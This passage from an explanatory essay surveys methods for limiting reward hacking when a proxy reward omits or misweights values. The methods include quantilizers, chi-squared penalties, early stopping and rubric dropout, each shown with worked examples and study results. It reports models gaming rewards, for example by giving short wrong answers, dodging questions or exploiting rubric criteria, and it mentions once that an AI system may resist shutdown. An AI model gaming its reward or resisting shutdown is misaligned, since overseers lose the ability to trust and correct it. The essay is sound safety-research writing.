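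Flanigan and Si also object to forcing people to choose. Someone torn between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers may answer arbitrarily, and a learner would treat the answer as a real trade-off. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed. Undecided answers can be common. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that medical experts found no significant difference in correctness between the answers in up to half of the pairs they judged.

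### Steeper returns at low levels

A designer who can't find the right weights can choose a form of reward that makes wrong ones less harmful. In the relief camp, logarithmic returns stopped the program from abandoning any good that had a positive weight. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply a similar idea to individual rewards before adding them up. In the version they selected, a reward *r* with a satisfactory level τ becomes

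ln(*r* − τ + 1) if *r* is above τ

β(*r* − τ) if *r* is at or below τ

They set τ to 0 and β to 2 and transformed only the harmlessness reward. Without the transformation, an answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has a total of 1, the same as an answer that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. With it, the totals are −1 and 0.7, so the harmless answer scores higher.

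The penalty is steeper than before, but unlike the logarithmic returns in the camp, it has a limit. Below the satisfactory level, a point of harmlessness is always worth two points of helpfulness, so an answer can still make up for being harmful by being very helpful.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a larger model to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the transformed version won 75% of the rest. The table counts ties as half a win and includes versions with only one of the two changes.

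| Change to the harmlessness reward | Preferred on harmlessness | Preferred on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper penalty and diminishing returns | 61% | 52% |
| Steeper penalty only | 57% | 59% |
| Diminishing returns only | 57% | 27% |

The steeper penalty did about as well alone as with diminishing returns. The last row is puzzling because diminishing returns alone never reward an extra point of harmlessness more than the plain sum does, yet the model trained with them dodged so many questions that its helpfulness collapsed. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain this.

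### A minimum instead of a price

A constraint sets the lowest acceptable level of one value and lets the agent optimise the others, so the designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between that value and the others. During training, an algorithm can enforce the minimum by raising the value's weight while the value is below the minimum and reducing the weight once the minimum is met.

Constraints can select outcomes that no weighted sum can, such as the steady courier style (speed 5, safety 5). Maximising speed while requiring safety of at least 5 selects this style, as long as the minimum applies to every trip and not just to the average.

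The drawback of a minimum is that the weight it implies can become absurd when conditions change. In the restaurant example, the owner values meals and satisfaction equally, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. A minimum of 6 for satisfaction then gives the same result as weighting satisfaction at 0.75 and meals at 1. The table shows what happens if the budget shrinks and neither rule changes.

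| Limit on the sum of squares | True utility with a minimum of 6 | True utility with a weight of 0.75 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 14 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 11.3 |
| 36 | 6 | 8.4 | 8.5 |

In the last row, the restaurant serves no meals because the whole budget goes to satisfaction. A minimum suits a value that the designer would refuse to let fall below some level, but the designer still has to know that level. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that sets thresholds on a language model's individual rewards, but finding those thresholds requires checks against the true objective.

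### Weights that change during training

Dynamic weighting adjusts the weights as the model learns. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* describes two methods. The first multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is higher if the latest version of the model has extended the trade-off frontier. This can't correct a wrong weight, because the ratios between weights stay the same. Under standard GRPO it shouldn't affect training, because GRPO's rescaling cancels a common factor. The improvements the paper reports for this method under GRPO may be due to chance.

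The second method does change the ratios. At each step, it multiplies an objective's weight by an exponential of its influence, which measures how much progress on that objective would also advance the others and how much is left to learn. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Under GRPO, the method matched the best accuracy from fixed weights, 83.6%, and its answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 for fixed weights. The model learned conciseness quickly, so the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight removed went to accuracy. The gains were limited for two other models in which shorter answers were less accurate.

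*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal, the standard deviation of each reward divided by its mean. Rewards that vary more relative to their average get more weight, so a reward that nearly every answer already earns gets less. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points on a test of calling software tools. With GRPO, it also raised the average score for summaries from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20. It added less than 3% to training time, compared with 159–189% for the influence-based method. The experiments used only two rewards at a time.

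This rule might have helped the mathematics model that learned to write short, wrong answers. If 5% of answers are correct and 98% are short enough, correctness gets 97% of the weight. But if no answer in the batch is correct, correctness gets no weight.

Both ways of changing the ratios can correct an imbalance in effective weights, but they respond to what the model can still learn, so the designer still has to supply the priorities. He and colleagues keep those priorities in a separate set of fixed weights. Xu and colleagues build one priority, medical risk, into the adjustment itself, which also raises the weight of difficult objectives and lowers the weight of redundant ones.

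### When users want different trade-offs

Weights that are right for one user may be wrong for another. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that standard training commits to a single average preference chosen by the developer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* argues that this makes the model less flexible. The more strongly training favours one set of weights, the more the model concentrates on the answers that are best by those weights, and the less often it produces answers that other users would prefer.

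For example, suppose a model can give a long answer that scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.2 for brevity, or a short one that scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weights (completeness : brevity) | Value of the long answer | Value of the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 : 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 : 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Strong training on the first set of weights makes the model give the long answer almost every time. Users with the second set then get 0.41 when they could have had 0.75. The paper proves that when some users' weights favour a different answer, training strongly enough on one set of weights gives worse results on average than generating varied answers and choosing among them once the user's weights are known.

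The proof compares training with an ideal selector that knows each user's weights and can search every answer without spending time or money. Building the weights into the model may be better if generating many answers is slow or expensive, or if people choose badly among them. The paper cites a study in which radiologists often overrode accurate AI predictions in favour of their own worse judgements.

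Training a separate model for every set of weights would take a lot of compute because, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes, there are usually far more sets of weights than objectives. That paper and *One Model for All* instead train a single model that adjusts to the weights a user requests. Another option is to train a few models and reuse them. Tsoi and Dönmez tried picking the model with the nearest weights and blending the two nearest models. Both helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained directly on the requested weights.

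### Values without a term

None of these methods can restore a value that has no term in the reward. The support assistant's formula omits privacy, so it implies no exchange rate for privacy that the company could reject. If the company prefers an answer that doesn't reveal another customer's address, a learner with terms only for correctness, politeness and speed will attribute the choice to one of those. Transforming the privacy score or setting a minimum for it requires having a privacy score. The influence method multiplies the existing weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero. Users who can set their own weights can set them only for the objectives on the list.

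Correcting the other weights can make the omission more harmful. Raising the weight on correctness from 5 to 460 gives the assistant a much stronger reason to reveal someone else's details whenever a correct answer depends on them.

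## What helps when the designer does not know which error was made?

A designer who cannot tell whether the proxy omits a value or undervalues it can still limit optimisation pressure. This can reduce the harm from either error, but it also loses some of the benefit of optimising, much more with some methods than with others.

### Quantilizers

MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* for goals that leave out part of what people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

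A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people have done in the same situation. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. At *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* shrinks it comes closer to choosing the best-scoring action.

Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer can't choose any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. So if the base actions do an average of *k* units of harm that the proxy doesn't count, the quantilizer does an average of at most *k*/*q* units.

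Suppose a delivery robot chooses among 1,000 routes that human couriers have ridden. The proxy counts the minutes saved, which are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The five fastest routes cross a school playground, and the owner considers each crossing as bad as losing 40 minutes. Copying a random courier then does uncounted harm equivalent to losing an average of 0.2 minutes per trip.

| Routes the robot chooses from | Minutes saved | Uncounted harm | True utility |
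|---|---|---|---|
| All (*q* = 1) | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Fastest half | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Fastest fifth | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Fastest tenth | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Fastest hundredth | 9.95 | 20 | −10 |
| Fastest route only | 10 | 40 | −30 |

The harm equals *k*/*q* in every row but the last, because the harmful routes are also the fastest. The bound is the same whether the proxy omits playgrounds or penalises them too little, since *k* covers whatever harm the proxy fails to count. To choose *q* well, though, the owner needs some idea of how much harm ordinary couriers do.

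The bound also assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Suppose that on five of the slowest routes, couriers carry groceries upstairs for elderly customers, an uncounted benefit of 40 per route. The couriers' average uncounted harm is now zero, but a robot that chooses from the fastest tenth of routes still does 2 units of harm and provides none of the benefit. Carey shows that if uncounted benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer no longer offers the best guarantee. Either imitation or full optimisation does better if the possible uncounted harm is limited, and only imitation offers any guarantee if it isn't.

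The bound has to apply to whole plans, because a robot that chose each of ten turns from its top tenth could make a particular route ten billion times as likely as before. Carey therefore treats a complete policy as a single choice.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, and on all three they beat agents that maximised the proxy. They did substantially better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game in which the proxy left out the designer's dislike of trapping the ball between two bumpers. The guarantee applies to that omission, but it assumes a perfect quantilizer, and Carey's quantilizers had to learn from a small number of recorded games, only 38 of the 380 at *q* = 0.1.

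### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares an agent with a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

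This definition explains how a sensible proxy can fail, as average speed did in Pan and colleagues' merging task. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so we cannot use the correlation between speed and commuting time in normal driving to predict what happens if a car stops there.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for spending its time differently from the reference policy. They measure the difference with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

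χ² = Σ (agent's share of time)² / (reference policy's share of time) − 1

The sum covers every combination of state and action. If human drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on slip roads, χ² is 0.01 when the agent spends 2% of its time stopped there and 24 when it spends half.

Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let *g* be the agent's gain in proxy reward over that policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

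gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

An extension by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considers every reward function that has the right correlation with the proxy and trains the agent against the worst of them. This gives a tighter bound:

gain in true reward ≥ *rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²)

For example, suppose *r* is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation.

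| χ² | Guaranteed gain, first bound | Guaranteed gain, tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

A given rise in the proxy is good evidence of improvement when the agent's behaviour has changed little, but the evidence weakens as the behaviour changes more. If the agent does something the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. Neither bound depends on which error the proxy contains.

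Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings, three of them from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The last column of the table shows the penalised agent's improvement as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward.

| Setting | Error in the proxy | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best χ² penalty | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Mismeasured value (speed for commuting time) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | 84% |
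| Pandemic | Omitted value (political cost) | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | 16% |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | Mismeasured value (cost for health) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes | Spurious term (standing in a sprinkler) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | Over 100% |
| Chatbot | Small reward model for a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Unknown |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every setting, but it achieved the least where the proxy omitted a value. This is probably because staying close to the reference policy roughly preserves that policy's political cost, and nothing in the proxy rewards lowering it. The experiments included only one omission and no misweighting, so they can't establish a general difference. The results are also better than a designer could achieve, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by checking the true reward.

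Chatbot training already uses a similar penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's word choices and the original model's. That penalty grows more slowly as the agent does things the reference policy rarely does. Penalising changes in actions can also miss large changes in results. In the blood glucose simulation, slightly smaller insulin doses eventually took patients far outside the healthy range, and policies trained with penalties on actions did no better than the reference policy.

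Liu and colleagues also tried a version for designers who know the right features but not their weights. It considers only rewards that are weighted sums of those features, and it shows which weights would hurt the trained agent most. This version did best when the worst-case reward used those features. When the researchers added features absent from training, its performance declined, while the general version's barely changed. Assuming the list of values is complete therefore helps with wrong weights but weakens the protection against omissions.

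### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, greater optimisation pressure eventually lowered the true reward.

The error in a proxy can be measured as the angle, θ, between the proxy and the true reward. The same measure works for lists of weights. In the recommender system, a proxy that omits one of the four equally weighted attributes is 30° from true utility, and so is a proxy that includes all four but gives one a weight of 3 instead of 1. The angle is therefore a measure of how large an error is, but not of which kind it is.

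One rule is to stop optimising the proxy when its gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A change in behaviour at an angle φ to the proxy raises the proxy at a rate proportional to cos φ. The change might lower true reward if φ and θ add up to more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ.

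Suppose the system starts at its best outcome, where true utility is 20. If the designer sets θ to 30°, the rule stops the program immediately with either of the two faulty proxies. If the designer sets θ to 10°, true utility falls to 18.8. Without the rule, it falls to 17.3.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule always prevented the fall in true reward, but using it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the assumed angle could fall, even though most would still be rising.

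Designers can estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of the results. But if the experts overlook the value that the proxy omits, the estimate will be too small, and the rule may allow as much harm as unrestricted optimisation.

Neth's rule of stopping when things get worse doesn't require an angle, but it does require people to notice the decline. Neth points out that the effects may be delayed and that a decline can have other causes, such as a natural disaster. Even after people notice, an institution may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a failing target, and an AI system may resist being switched off. A decline is harder to notice when an attribute was omitted, because it may have no score that someone can watch. An undervalued attribute does have a score, as conciseness did in Xia and colleagues' rubrics.

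### Several reward models

A designer can also train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This helps if the models make different mistakes. For example, if five models each give safety a slightly wrong weight and their errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error by more than half. But if all five omit safety, neither the average nor the lowest score will account for it.

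Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies in general. The two reward models in the rent-seeking experiment had quite different biases, but neither measured factual accuracy, so combining them would not have measured it either. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot test, training against several reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. All answers to a given question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

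They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge and used a stronger judge to score the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores over the last 200 of 600 training steps.

| Model size (parameters) | Medicine: full rubric | Medicine: 30% dropped | Medicine: 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | Science: 30% dropped | Science: 50% dropped |
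|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout barely lowered scores on the training rubrics. Dropping 60% of the criteria was too much, and the largest model scored half a point below the full-rubric version in medicine. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers also made results worse, with a score of 27.0%. The researchers suggest that these were the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

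Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout. With the full rubric, the largest model peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, higher than its late averages with dropout. But finding the peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about twenty times as much to run, whereas dropout requires no extra judging.

Dropout mainly reduces the harm from mismeasured values. For the largest model, dropping half the criteria reduced the share of criteria that the weaker judge credited and the stronger judge rejected from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine, and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Dropout does not correct a wrong weight, because every criterion keeps roughly its original relative weight over many steps, and it does not restore a missing value, because it adds no new criteria.

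Randomly leaving out criteria also works less well when several of them reward nearly the same thing. If two criteria reward a tidy summary and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half, and it improved the results in both subjects at every model size.

### How much information would a safe proxy need?

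Marklund and colleagues' case for limiting capability rests on a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/*a*) × KL(*v*‖*b*)

Here *a* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The safety threshold is *v*, and *b* is roughly the value an agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of two coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *b*.

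If *v* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/*b*, so it would be about 19 bits even if *b* were one in a trillion. The bound reaches their estimate only if *b* is vastly smaller than that or *a* is far below one in a billion, and nobody has measured either number.

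Goldilocks' Law, the result that a limited proxy can be useful under moderate optimisation pressure, doesn't depend on that estimate. With a little pressure, the agent slightly favours higher proxy scores when choosing among baseline policies that seemed equally good. But the proof shows only that this works for some proxy, which may not be the designer's.

Limiting an AI's capability reduces its usefulness most when people want it to do something they don't know how to do themselves. Marklund and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer without telling it how. An agent that stays close to familiar behaviour is less likely to find a cure. They suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, with the designer commenting on what it does and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. This could reveal a missing value without greatly reducing capability, if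 the designer recognises the problem when it appears.
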